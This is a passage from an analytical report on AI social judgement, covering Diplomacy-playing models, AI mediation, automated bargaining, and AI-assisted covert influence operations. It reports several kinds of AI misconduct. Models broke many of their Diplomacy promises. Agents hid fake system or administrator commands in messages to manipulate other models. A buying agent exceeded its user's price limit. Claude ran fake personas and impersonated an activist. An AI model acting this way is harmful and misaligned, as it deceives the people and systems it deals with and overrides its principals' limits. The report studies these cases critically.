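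In one game, the player running Italy had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it on the next turn. When Russia asked about the attack, the adviser suggested feigning ignorance and shifting the blame. The player ignored Russia's question and asked Turkey, which had a unit next to Warsaw, for support. Turkey agreed and Warsaw held. The player showed good judgement by turning to Turkey, while the adviser had only suggested how to answer Russia. One anecdote proves little, but researchers can easily overlook the choice of partner when they score messages one at a time.

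Professional Diplomacy players have also learned from the machines' moves. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), they discuss games against Cicero and against Diplodocus, a program for the version of Diplomacy without messages. In that version, players have to infer each other's intentions from the moves, and experienced humans sometimes make a move just to send a signal. Diplodocus often gave up areas that human players would consider vital to defend and pushed into others that were easier to hold.

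### General-purpose language models at the board

Cicero was built only to play Diplomacy. Researchers have since tested general chatbots, which have no special training for the game and no separate planner. The tests used models from 2024 and 2025 that newer ones have replaced, so the scores are out of date, but the difficulties in interpreting them remain.

*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared models in Diplomacy with and without negotiation. In four-agent games, OpenAI's o1 finished with 17 supply centres when nobody could talk and 10 when everyone could. Its predecessor, o1-preview, fell from 15 to 11. Weaker models stayed level or gained a little. Yao and colleagues suggest that intense social interaction disrupts the planning of otherwise strong models.

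The paper's own figures fit poorly with the explanation that negotiating muddled o1's planning. Muddled planning should have made more of its orders fail, but the share of its moves that succeeded rose from 70% to 85% when negotiation was allowed, and for attacks it rose from 44% to 83%. Other players also accepted 67% of its proposals, the highest rate of any model. However, o1 was notably peaceful, sending about nine conciliatory messages for every hostile one, and it may have made agreements that left it with less territory.

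Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) noticed something similar in *Democratizing Diplomacy*. They built software that lets almost any language model play the full game, and had each model play France against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with the other powers even as its army grew, but it scored about the same as Kimi K2, which had much worse relations with them. When they repeated the games without negotiation, o3 scored clearly higher than Kimi K2. They suspect that good relations made o3 less likely to take territory from friendly powers.

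If that is right, a model can be good at making allies and bad at choosing when to leave them. Human players would consider both part of the same skill. But Diplomacy results vary a lot between matches, and nobody has shown that o1 or o3 did worse for this reason.

Neither study compared the models with people at Diplomacy. Yao and colleagues compared models with people at Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and must work out what their partners' hints mean. They collected 54,977 human games and report that no model reached even the bottom quarter of human scores. Hidden-role games such as Werewolf and Avalon, where some players secretly belong to the other side, test lying and suspicion more directly than Hanabi does. But Duffy and colleagues point out that the Avalon benchmark lacks Diplomacy's long games and shifting coalitions.

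### How often models break their promises

Duffy and colleagues also measured how well four models kept their promises, over eight games each. One AI judge picked out the promises in each model's messages and sorted them into types. A second judge checked the orders that followed. The table shows the share of promises each model broke.

| Model | To defend or not attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit |
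|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Overall, the models broke between 35% (Gemini) and 51% (Kimi K2) of their promises. These rates are not comparable with Cicero's 0.8%, because that figure is a share of all messages, and most messages contained no promise.

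Duffy and colleagues interpret the pattern as strategic, with the models keeping promises that demand little of them and breaking those that would limit their freedom most. But incompetence could also explain the pattern. A model can stay neutral by doing nothing, but to support another player it must give a correct order to the right unit in the right place. The judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the game software rejected 6–14% of the models' orders as invalid. The models had particular trouble with support orders. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, most models also failed more than half the time when they tried to support another player's unit.

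Whether promised support was missing because of treachery or a blunder affects what the figures show about the models, even though it makes no difference to the ally whose attack failed. A well-timed betrayal shows that a player has judged the situation well, which a forgotten or garbled order does not. A better test would compare the model's private plans with its promises, as Wongkamjan and colleagues could do with Cicero.

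The researchers' instructions also changed how the models played. At first, 59% of Mistral Small's orders left its units standing still. This fell to 24% after the researchers rewrote the instructions to demand constant attack. With the same instructions, Devstral-Small won nine out of ten games as France, up from three. Some of what looks like a model's character as a negotiator may therefore come from instructions that a person wrote.

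In another experiment, various models played Turkey and tried to win over six hostile powers, all run by Mistral Small. Appeals to reason, fairness or empathy achieved very little, and lies worked 11% of the time. The most successful method was a fake administrator command hidden in the message, which worked 31% of the time. This method exploits a weakness in the model receiving the message and requires no understanding of what anyone wants. Results from models persuading other models therefore transfer poorly to people.

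### How people negotiate, and how models differ

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label messages from human games for eight tactics, such as proposing moves, giving reasons, building rapport and apologising. They then checked which tactics were associated with gains in supply centres.

All eight tactics correlated with players' results, but weakly. Talk about specific moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in results. Rapport was next, at 0.20. A statistical model using all eight tactics correctly predicted whether a player would gain supply centres about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Eventual winners used more of these tactics than losers at every stage, even when they held the same number of centres.

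These correlations may not be causal, because a player in a promising position has more to propose and more people eager to listen. If they are causal, concrete proposals help most and rapport also helps. That fits Cicero's record fairly well, since Cicero was built to make concrete proposals but did not plan for rapport.

Li and colleagues then gave three small open models 1,000 moments from human games and had them write the next message. The models' style differed from the humans', most persistently in offering fewer personal thoughts and less reassurance. Further training on 18,420 messages from players who later gained supply centres brought all three closer to human style. None of the models played a game, so it is unknown whether sounding more human would have won them allies. The 2024 results give some reason to doubt it would, since Cicero's messages were human enough to fool a league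 but persuaded less often than people's did.

### From the board to politics

Political alliances differ from those in Diplomacy in several ways that affect what a machine's success at the game is worth.

The rules of Diplomacy are fixed, so a program can list every legal order and practise against itself as many times as needed. Cicero's greatest strength depends on both. In politics, someone can bring in a new issue, leak a document or invite another party to the talks, and nobody has a simulator for practising against such moves.

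The players' goals are also known. Everybody wants supply centres, so Cicero could calculate how much England would gain by breaking a promise. When WikiLeaks approached the invented hacktivist in 2016, the Russian operators had to work out what WikiLeaks wanted and what it might do with the material. Finding out what particular people want is a large part of social judgement, and Diplomacy players know most of this in advance. They also know who their possible allies are, because these are always the other six players.

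Players of Diplomacy start with roughly equal power, and in the 2022 league they could not see each other's usernames, so no one's reputation could help or hurt them. In politics, by contrast, a party leader has voters, a record and colleagues who will hold her to her word. People may also treat a program differently when they know what it is. In the 2024 games, they trusted it less and lied to it more, apparently because they believed it would not hold a grudge.

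A game of Diplomacy also ends, so a player who betrays an ally on the last turn faces no consequences, while a politician may need the same ally's vote next month. High rates of broken promises among models in a short game with strangers are therefore weak evidence of how those models would treat partners who remember a betrayal.

Diplomacy is in some ways a harder setting for a program than politics is. Only one player can win outright, which strains every alliance from the start, and no court or contract can enforce a promise. Partners in politics can often both gain, and they can put their agreement in writing. A program that makes honest, mutually useful proposals might do better under those conditions than in the game, and bargaining over real stakes would test this more directly.

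Researchers could fairly easily make Diplomacy a better test by having the same people and programs play a long series of games under permanent names. A player who betrayed an ally in one game would then have fewer allies in the next, and Cicero might start to lose games because it plans only for the current turn.

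## Bringing opposed people to an agreement

Players in Diplomacy bargain for themselves, but people who disagree sometimes turn to a mediator. A machine might suit that role because it has nothing to gain from either side. The best-known attempt is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a divided group can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will agree.

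### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

The system imitates caucus mediation, in which a mediator hears each person privately before proposing something that all of them might accept. The groups usually had five members, who spent about 15 minutes on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each round had five steps:

1. Each member privately wrote a short paragraph, usually with an opinion and a reason for it.
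2. A language model drafted a large number of candidate group statements, for example 32, from these paragraphs.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the candidates, given what that member had written. The system combined the predicted rankings as if it were counting votes.
4. The members ranked the leading candidates themselves, and the winning statement went back to the group.
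5. Each member privately wrote a critique of the winner. The system then drafted and selected again with the critiques added, and the group held another vote.

The counting rule favours statements that beat each rival one to one. Suppose statement A lowers the voting age for all elections, B lowers it for local elections only, and C leaves it alone. The system predicts that two members would rank the statements A, B, C, two would rank them C, B, A, and one would rank them B, A, C. Only one person puts B first, but B wins because three of the five prefer it to A and three prefer it to C.

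Predicting what a particular person will accept is a form of social judgement, although here the system had only a paragraph to go on. These predictions also seem to have mattered. The developers tested versions of the system with parts removed, and *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' success. Tailoring added little in the persuasion experiments, but a persuader can try several arguments, whereas a mediator has to find one text that five people will accept.

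### How well it worked

The experiments involved 5,734 British adults. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators had training and could earn a generous bonus each time the group preferred their statement. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

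The machine had a modest lead over the human mediators, who were not professionals. Its statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but group members still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of the group's opinions. The comparison covered only first drafts, because the human mediators had no critique round. When the machine received critiques, groups preferred its revised statement to its first one about two-thirds of the time. A good human mediator might have improved a statement at least as much after hearing the objections.

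The developers also measured whether groups became less divided:

group agreement = the difference between the share who agree with a position and the share who disagree

Group agreement rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person changing sides in one of every five groups. In a group of five, a four-to-one split scores 60 points and a three-to-two split scores 20, so one person changing sides is worth 40 points. In one set of groups, the share that ended up unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

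Agreement did not change in 75 further groups whose members rated each other's opinions but never saw a group statement. Groups seemed to converge in much the same way when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. Tessler and colleagues therefore suspect that the procedure itself brings people together. If they are right, a group needs a good joint statement to react to, and it matters less who wrote it.

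A mediator can also produce agreement by favoring the majority's views. The researchers checked for this by placing opinions and statements on a common scale. In the groups that disagreed, minorities made up 29% of the members. Their views received a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, evidently because the critiques gave them a second chance to make their case.

### Replications, critics and real assemblies

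The developers repeated the procedure in 2023 with 200 people representative of the British population. This "virtual citizens' assembly" discussed nine subjects over three weekly sessions. Support for making it easier to enter the country as an asylum seeker rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no expert testimony and had no power to decide anything. No independent replication seems to have appeared.

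Other researchers have tested AI in supporting roles. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, had some participants talk through their own views with a chatbot before a small-group discussion. Across 391 groups, discussions after this preparation were about 0.3 standard deviations better reasoned and more respectful than discussions without it. The gain was largest in groups that disagreed. But better conversations do not always lead to agreement. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in each political conversation an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, but nobody's policy positions changed.

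Public bodies have begun to try digital deliberation too, but with different tools. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, by the think tank Demos, describes a trial with Camden Council in London in which more than 1,200 residents answered a question about social care and 41 of them then discussed it online. Demos reports that having participants see each other on video at the start was crucial for building relationships, and that several disliked the audio-only discussions. Tessler and colleagues concede that their procedure, in which people never meet, may miss this part of deliberation.

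Some critics object to using AI to bring people to agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with Habermas's idea of deliberation, since he did not think discussion should be steered towards agreement. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, object to treating democracy's troubles as problems for technology to fix. DemNext, which works on citizens' assemblies, accepts AI for tasks such as translation but warns against AI that weighs competing views on citizens' behalf.

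The developers reply that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because the process was fair. This answers part of Volpe's objection but not DemNext's, because the simulated election still weighs the competing views. The members vote and can object afterwards, so the decision remains theirs. That safeguard would be weaker if AI representatives also took over the members' part, as *Habermolt* (2026) proposes. The proposal responds to a real limit, since participants still have to read, write and come back even though AI has made the mediator faster.

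In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) took 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle and replaced each person with an AI agent that started from that person's answer. The agents reached full consensus far more often than the people had, by 34 to 44 percentage points in the fairer comparisons. About a fifth of the people had never posted anything, while the agents almost always spoke up. Political disputes differ from logic puzzles, but someone who used such agents to forecast whether a group would reach agreement would probably be too optimistic.

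### When agents bargain

Unlike endorsing a statement, bargaining requires each side to give something up. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment on AI bargaining, an MIT-led competition. People from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with one another over 180,000 times. In one scenario the agents haggled over the price of a chair, where a gain for one side is a loss for the other. The other two scenarios, a rental contract and a job offer, involved several issues, so both sides could come out ahead by conceding on one issue in return for another.

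A language model scored each set of instructions for warmth (being friendly and sympathetic) and for dominance (being assertive and pressing one's own interest). Warm agents reached more deals. Dominant agents earned more from the deals they made, but they and their partners created less value between them. Warm agents tended to earn less per deal, so their advantage came from failing less often:

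average gain = share of negotiations that end in a deal × average gain per deal

A ruthless negotiator can gain more from each deal and still do worse overall because it closes fewer deals. In an invented example, a ruthless agent gains 55 points per deal but closes only 70% of its negotiations, for an average of 38.5 points per negotiation. A warm agent gains 48 points per deal and closes 90%, for an average of about 43. Something similar happened in MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), where other agents routinely walked away from "The Art of the Deal", an agent instructed to use ruthless tactics.

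A negotiator can be both warm and dominant. The agent "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all and then use everything it learned to get the best terms, and it did well both at making deals and at profiting from them. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it has to keep negotiating.

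These results are weaker evidence about human negotiation than the headlines suggest. Warmth was not randomly assigned, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. The agents negotiated with other agents, which have presumably learned from human writing how people respond to courtesy. The agents also only carried out strategies that people had chosen in advance.

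Two of the most successful agents did not rely on charm. The overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared methodically before each negotiation, working out its own priorities, the other side's likely priorities and when it should walk away. It reached a deal 81% of the time. "Inject+Voss" claimed more value than any other agent by disguising a request for the other side's private limits as a system instruction. The trick resembles the fake administrator commands in Diplomacy, and most people would see through it. The agents it negotiated with rated the experience among the worst in the competition.

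*Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents, which calculate their offers from probabilities, in the same games with several players. The Bayesian agents gained the most, even though other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. People and language models did about equally well overall. If this kind of bargaining depends on social judgement, the language models had enough of it to match people, but the most successful players relied on calculation.

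An agent that bargains for someone else can also exceed its authority. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone, but whose agent agreed to pay $900 after talking the price down from about $1,000. In the same research, buyers paid around 2% more when their agents were weaker than the sellers'.

### What a political coalition needs

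A coalition needs more than terms that its members like. William Riker's *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), a founding work on the subject, treats coalition-building as a contest in which leaders attract members with side payments, such as a post, a favour, or support on some other question. Since each extra member requires another side payment, Riker expected leaders to build coalitions just large enough to win. A coalition leader is often content to leave 49% of the group unhappy, whereas the Habermas Machine is designed to find a statement that everyone can endorse.

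Riker also expected leaders who lack information to build larger coalitions, as insurance. Suppose a leader needs 51 votes and believes that each promised vote has a 90% chance of turning up, independently of the others. She needs about 61 promises to be 95% sure of winning. A leader who knows which colleagues will keep their word needs only 51. In this example, social judgement saves a leader ten side payments.

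Members must also believe the promises they receive. In *Making and Breaking Governments* (1996), Michael Laver and Kenneth Shepsle argue that a party's promise to run a ministry against its own preferences is hard to believe, because ministers have a good deal of freedom once in office. Coalition partners therefore look at who gets which ministry. Someone must also be able to punish defection, for instance by withholding support the next time the defector needs it.

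| What a coalition needs | Habermas Machine experiments | AI bargaining competition |
|---|---|---|
| Terms that members can accept | Tested with people | Tested between agents |
| Side payments | Left out | Partly tested, since agents could trade one issue for another |
| Credible commitments | Left out, since nobody had to act on a statement | Left out, since the exercise ended with the deal |
| Knowing who can deliver votes | Left out, since members spoke only for themselves | Left out, since each agent could close the deal alone |
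| Punishing defection | Left out | Left out, since the agents' encounters were one-offs |

The board game Diplomacy fills some of these gaps, because its players can break their word. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* describes simulations in which programs that punished partners for breaking agreements greatly reduced what cheats could gain. Such punishment requires a memory and a rule, but no special insight into people. However, none of the experiments described here required a machine to find out which of a hundred legislators could persuade five others to join an agreement.

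### Unstated interests and accountability

The best argument for human judgement is that people often don't say what they want. A councillor may say she objects to a housing scheme because of the traffic when she is really worried that a rival will get the credit. The Habermas Machine would draft a statement about traffic, but a colleague who has known her for years might guess her real concern and let her announce the scheme.

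The experiments can't refute this, because they gave the human mediators no such history to draw on. They do weaken the broader claim that only a human can find acceptable terms among people who have stated their views. It is also unclear how often people guess hidden motives correctly. The Diplomacy players who tried to spot each other's lies did little better than chance, though they had known each other for hours rather than years.

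A union negotiator's position makes her accountable. Her members can vote her out over a bad deal, which gives both sides a reason to take her word seriously. If an AI agent overspends by $400, its user pays and the agent loses nothing. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that democratic institutions cannot yet govern deliberation that relies on AI, so a citizen who objected to a machine's summary might not find anyone answerable for it.

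A person can be accountable for an agreement without negotiating it. MIT Sloan notes that Maersk and Vodafone, like Walmart, use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers. The company is responsible for the resulting contract, and a court can enforce it, but courts will not generally enforce a promise to vote for a colleague's bill. A party leader could let a machine draft the terms and even suggest the trades, but her colleagues would still rely on her record to decide whether to believe her, and she would still have to decide whether to believe them.

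## Fake accounts and posts written with chatbots

People who run fake accounts don't have the reputation with their readers that a party leader has with her colleagues, so they invent personas and hope readers take them for real. Operators have used language models for this work since at least 2023, at first mainly to write and later also to run parts of the personas.

### One batch of posts, very different audiences

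In February 2026, OpenAI described a group of ChatGPT accounts that it called "Fish Food". Their users had links to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. They prompted ChatGPT mostly in Russian and had it write posts in Russian, English and Spanish. Some posts appeared under the Rybar name, and others appeared on accounts that declared no connection to it.

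In one case the model wrote seven short posts from a single prompt, and six X accounts each published one. The most-viewed post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

The top post had about 2,600 times as many views as the bottom one, but its account had about 725 times as many followers. The large account's post got 0.25 views per follower and the small account's got 0.07, a difference of less than four to one. Wording, timing or the kind of followers each account had could explain the remaining difference.

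OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI. That seems right, although nobody assigned the posts to accounts at random, and views are a poor measure of influence and may not come from people. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that buys fake engagement every year to test the platforms' defences, found in its sixth test that such engagement was still widely available.

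The comparison also doesn't show how an account gets 600,000 followers, which may take years of judging what readers want, or may take money. Rybar's sales plans went beyond posts. One user asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, that included local agents and large public events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign that any of this had happened on the ground. It rated Fish Food at the top of Category 3 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far content spreads.

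### Campaigns that reached almost nobody

Most operations had no large accounts to post from. In the China-based campaign described in OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025), ChatGPT wrote English posts attacking the Philippine president and Cantonese posts attacking Hong Kong democracy activists. It also suggested how to start a TikTok challenge and chose background music. People picked the targets and ran the accounts, many of which had stock photographs or default usernames. Often the only replies came from the operators' other accounts. In one case, ChatGPT wrote both an attack on Hong Kong activists and a reply praising them, and the operators posted the two from separate accounts. The campaign reached Category 2.

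OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more Chinese-origin groups. The "Data Center Bandwagon" operators probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. They had ChatGPT write comments and make images blaming AI data centres for higher household electricity bills, and posted them on X next to links to genuine news stories. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity. The "Tech and Tariffs" operators asked ChatGPT for comments and cartoons criticising American trade policy, and told it to show President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. That campaign stayed in Category 1.

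The Data Center Bandwagon staff seem to have understood the problem. In their work reports, they discussed building personas with believable daily lives and testing which topics drew an audience. They also tried to reach the audience of a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer. Posing as Chinese immigrants in America, including students, mothers and clerks, they had ChatGPT write messages encouraging the YouTuber to talk about the failures of US policy. This requires guessing what a particular person might be willing to do, which flooding X with comments does not. It is unknown whether the messages had any effect.

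Adding people did not solve the problem of reach. A ChatGPT user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked the model to polish reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". One report claimed that a single province had 300 operators. Another said that a unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments.

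The same user claimed more success in harassing individuals. Operators had spread a fake obituary of one dissident and filed thousands of complaints against another's posts, and according to the reports, some targets had become less active or given up. OpenAI could confirm only part of this. Intimidation involves knowing what a particular person fears, but the Chinese police can also question people and visit their families, and a dissident who goes quiet may be responding to that more than to anything posted online.

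Two other operations did badly on social media but still reached Category 4 because real news sites published their articles. "Trolling Stone" defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. Its Facebook pages had a few hundred followers each, and typical posts drew fewer than ten reactions, but regional Argentine outlets published some of its articles. "No Bell" placed articles on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, a scholar who apparently does not exist. In both cases, ChatGPT wrote or edited the text, and editors at the news sites decided to publish it.

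### A model that decided when to comment

In these campaigns, people decided when and where to post. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an operation that left some of those decisions to Claude while running more than 100 personas on X and Facebook for paying clients. Claude wrote each persona's comments, kept its politics consistent, and decided whether it should like, share, comment on or ignore other users' posts. The operator built the system and set the political aims, which according to The Hacker News (2025) involved supporting or undermining European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan interests.

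Knowing when to speak and when to keep quiet is part of social judgement, so this model was exercising some. How well it did so is much less clear. Anthropic reports that the operation engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but a persona can engage with someone by liking a post, and the figure does not measure how many people replied or noticed.

Nothing the personas posted went viral. Anthropic attributes this to the operator's strategy of seeking long-term engagement around moderate views. That may be true, but an operator might also give a client this explanation if the posts had simply failed to attract attention. A useful test would have been to let the model choose when to post half of the comments, post the rest at random times, and compare how many replies each half got from real people.

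### Nine operations from 2026

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described nine more influence operations. The table shows how they divided the work.

| Operation | What Claude did | What people supplied | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts, and scored employees' articles | Talking points and a radio station | 4 |
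| French advertising agency | Wrote and rewrote news for about 70 fake sites | Choice of countries and political slant | 2 |
| Turkish firm targeting Malaysia | Built software for profiling voters and running about 1,000 fake accounts | Voter data and political aims | 2 |
| Russian state media staff | Wrote articles, captions and voiceovers | Source material, editing and established outlets | None given |
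| Three Iranian state bodies | Wrote campaign plans, manuals and posts | Doctrine, activists and channels | 3 |
| One operator in Bangladesh | Invented headlines and stories in batches | Political slant and video distribution | 3 |
| Iranian opposition network | Wrote posts, profiled people and impersonated an activist | Committee approval and the group's own media | 2 |
| One operator in Kenya | Wrote posts in batches of 50 | Topics, talking points and hashtags | 1 |
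| Operation linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Wrote reports, testimony and profiles of politicians | Doctrine, money and about 300 accounts | 3 |

Claude saved these operators a lot of work. Working alone, the Bangladeshi operator used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. The French agency's sites published 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of the articles Anthropic found drew little visible response, and on one day the sites revealed their coordination by publishing nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

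The Malaysian case shows that an operator's own figures can be misleading. Its dashboard showed millions of views for one senior official's account, but users of the software could set how many artificial views each target should receive.

The widest genuine reach came from state broadcasters. In the Central African Republic, the operators got airtime on the national broadcaster in exchange for places on a Russian training programme for journalists. This was a small alliance, and nothing in the account suggests that Claude arranged it. Claude did help manage the station's staff by recommending whom to keep and whom to dismiss. In the UAE-linked operation, Claude wrote testimony for the UN Human Rights Council, but two real people had to deliver the speeches.

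### Operations that held conversations

Only one of the nine influence operations clearly involved sustained private conversations. In that operation, people linked to the Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had a Claude-based agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. The agent then discussed politics with his contacts, who apparently did not know AI was involved. The operators also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people from about 52,000 archived messages.

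This is closer to reading individual people than anything the posting campaigns did. But the contacts already trusted the activist, so the agent started with that trust and only had to avoid losing it. Anthropic does not report that anyone changed their mind or acted as a result.

The other case appears in the report's section on surveillance. An operator aligned with the Chinese government wanted information about Uyghur units in the Syrian army and tried to recruit people with access to them, offering some of them money. Claude profiled possible recruits and rated how approachable they were. It also drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, translated the replies and advised the operator during conversations that lasted several days. The operator knew no Arabic and so depended on Claude for nearly everything that was said.

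In this case a model helped choose whom to approach, how to word the approach and how to respond to the answers, and these tasks make up most of social judgement. The operator still set the goal and decided what to send. Anthropic suspects that an intelligence officer was meant to take over afterwards, as senior staff did in the final stage of the compounds' scams. Claude also refused some requests, including one for covert interrogation. The case shows that an operator was willing to rely on a model's judgement, but no result is known, so it is unclear whether that judgement was any good.

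### A propaganda site before and after it adopted AI

We can't tell from any of these cases how the same operation would have done without a model. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) makes a rough version of that comparison by studying DC Weekly, a Russian-backed site that posed as an American news outlet and switched to AI while it was running. Until September 2023 the site copied articles from a few other sites, mainly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, and inserted its own name. From 20 September its articles were reworded, and one carried a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

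The researchers analysed 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period beforehand. The researchers chose that period because output had fallen in the two months before the switch, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the gain. Still, the operators may have changed other things at the same time, such as staff numbers.

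The model also did some editorial work. It scored candidate stories for importance, giving 75 to a Fox News story about alleged abuses at the US tax agency, and rewrote articles in a set tone. One leaked note described a "cynical tone when discussing the US government, NATO, or US politicians". The operators must have specified that slant, but it is unclear whether a person made the final choice of stories.

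Wack and colleagues also argue that AI let the site cover a wider range of subjects. They used software that estimates how much of each article belongs to each of 28 topics, and calculated the entropy of those shares:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₂₈ log p₂₈)

An article entirely about one topic scores 0, and one split evenly between two topics scores 0.69 with natural logarithms. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, though the paper describes it as almost double.

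This measure captures the mix of topics within each article rather than across the site, so a site that published 28 articles, each purely about a different topic, would score 0. The change in sources is better evidence for the claim. After the switch, the site could translate Russian state media and take stories from mainstream American outlets, because the model could add the slant that the originals lacked.

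In a survey experiment, Wack and colleagues found that the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones and that the site seemed no less credible. The operators had more than doubled their output without losing quality. The earlier articles were mostly copied from other outlets' partisan journalism, so the model was matching ordinary partisan writing. Similarly, Stanford HAI (2024) reports that Americans surveyed found GPT-3's articles nearly as persuasive as real covert propaganda on the same six topics.

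Most of DC Weekly's articles probably served to make the site look like a newspaper. The operation's successes were more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, that the researchers call carefully crafted. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated a claim that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. That would put the operation in Category 5. Somebody had evidently judged what opponents of aid to Ukraine would want to repeat. If that was a person, as seems likely for 2023, human judgement about an audience did more for the operation's reach than thousands of rewritten articles.

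### How well people did without AI

The record of operations run by people weakens the case that most AI-written campaigns had low reach because they lacked a human touch. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 working on its 2016 campaign. At its height, the campaign published almost 1,000 items a week, or about two and a half per person, across 470 pages, accounts and groups. Its content reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook.

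Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) found in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, as mentioned earlier, that the agency's tweets had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The agency's staff could read replies, adjust their personas and choose when to post, and the agency had far more people than most of the operators in the 2026 reports.

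The result does not rule out an effect, because exposure to the tweets was not randomly assigned and a small effect among a few heavily exposed users would be hard to detect. The study also covers only Twitter, not the agency's work on Facebook or the leaked emails. Still, the result means that a chatbot campaign with no detectable effect on opinion may have done no worse than the most famous human campaign.

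### The argument about AI swarms

The 2026 *Science* paper by Schroeder and colleagues on swarms of AI agents describes systems more capable than any of these. It starts from evidence that models can cheaply write falsehoods that readers rate as more human-like than falsehoods written by people. A swarm could imitate how opinions spread through a real community, so a reader who met the same view from twenty apparently unconnected neighbours might take it for common sense.

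That last step has some psychological support. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* points to the "illusory truth effect", people's tendency to find a statement more believable after hearing it several times. Older campaigns exploited this by posting the same message from many accounts. A model can reword each copy, which should make the repetition harder to spot. This kind of influence would depend on faking the number and standing of the people posting, and a swarm could do that without understanding any particular reader very well.

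Evidence from campaigns so far mostly supports sceptics such as Simon and Altay, who expect attention to stay scarce. The security company Recorded Future examined Doppelganger, a Russian operation that probably used AI for some of its articles. An analyst told CyberScoop that the operation's social media posts got "a handful or so of views" each. But Microsoft analysts, cited in the same article, reported that AI-generated images in Chinese campaigns had drawn more engagement from real users.

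Models have also had trouble running campaigns alone. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarises Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026. It was more capable than earlier models but needed substantial human direction for most steps, and it could not manage personas and networks effectively by itself. Newer models may do better. *The robots are trying to destroy democracy, but first, a typo*, a newsletter by endhitz, reports a University of Southern California study in which agents coordinated propaganda with no human direction. It also cites the analysis firm Graphika, which found that most AI content from Russian and Chinese state campaigns was "slop", including sites that published their prompts in headlines.

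These findings can be reconciled, because agents can coordinate perfectly and still have no audience. In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who make and people who counter such material in Taiwan and India. They identified efficiency as a primary concern, ahead of the deceptive deepfakes that get most of the attention. Greater efficiency makes an operation cheaper, but it increases influence only if the extra material reaches an audience.

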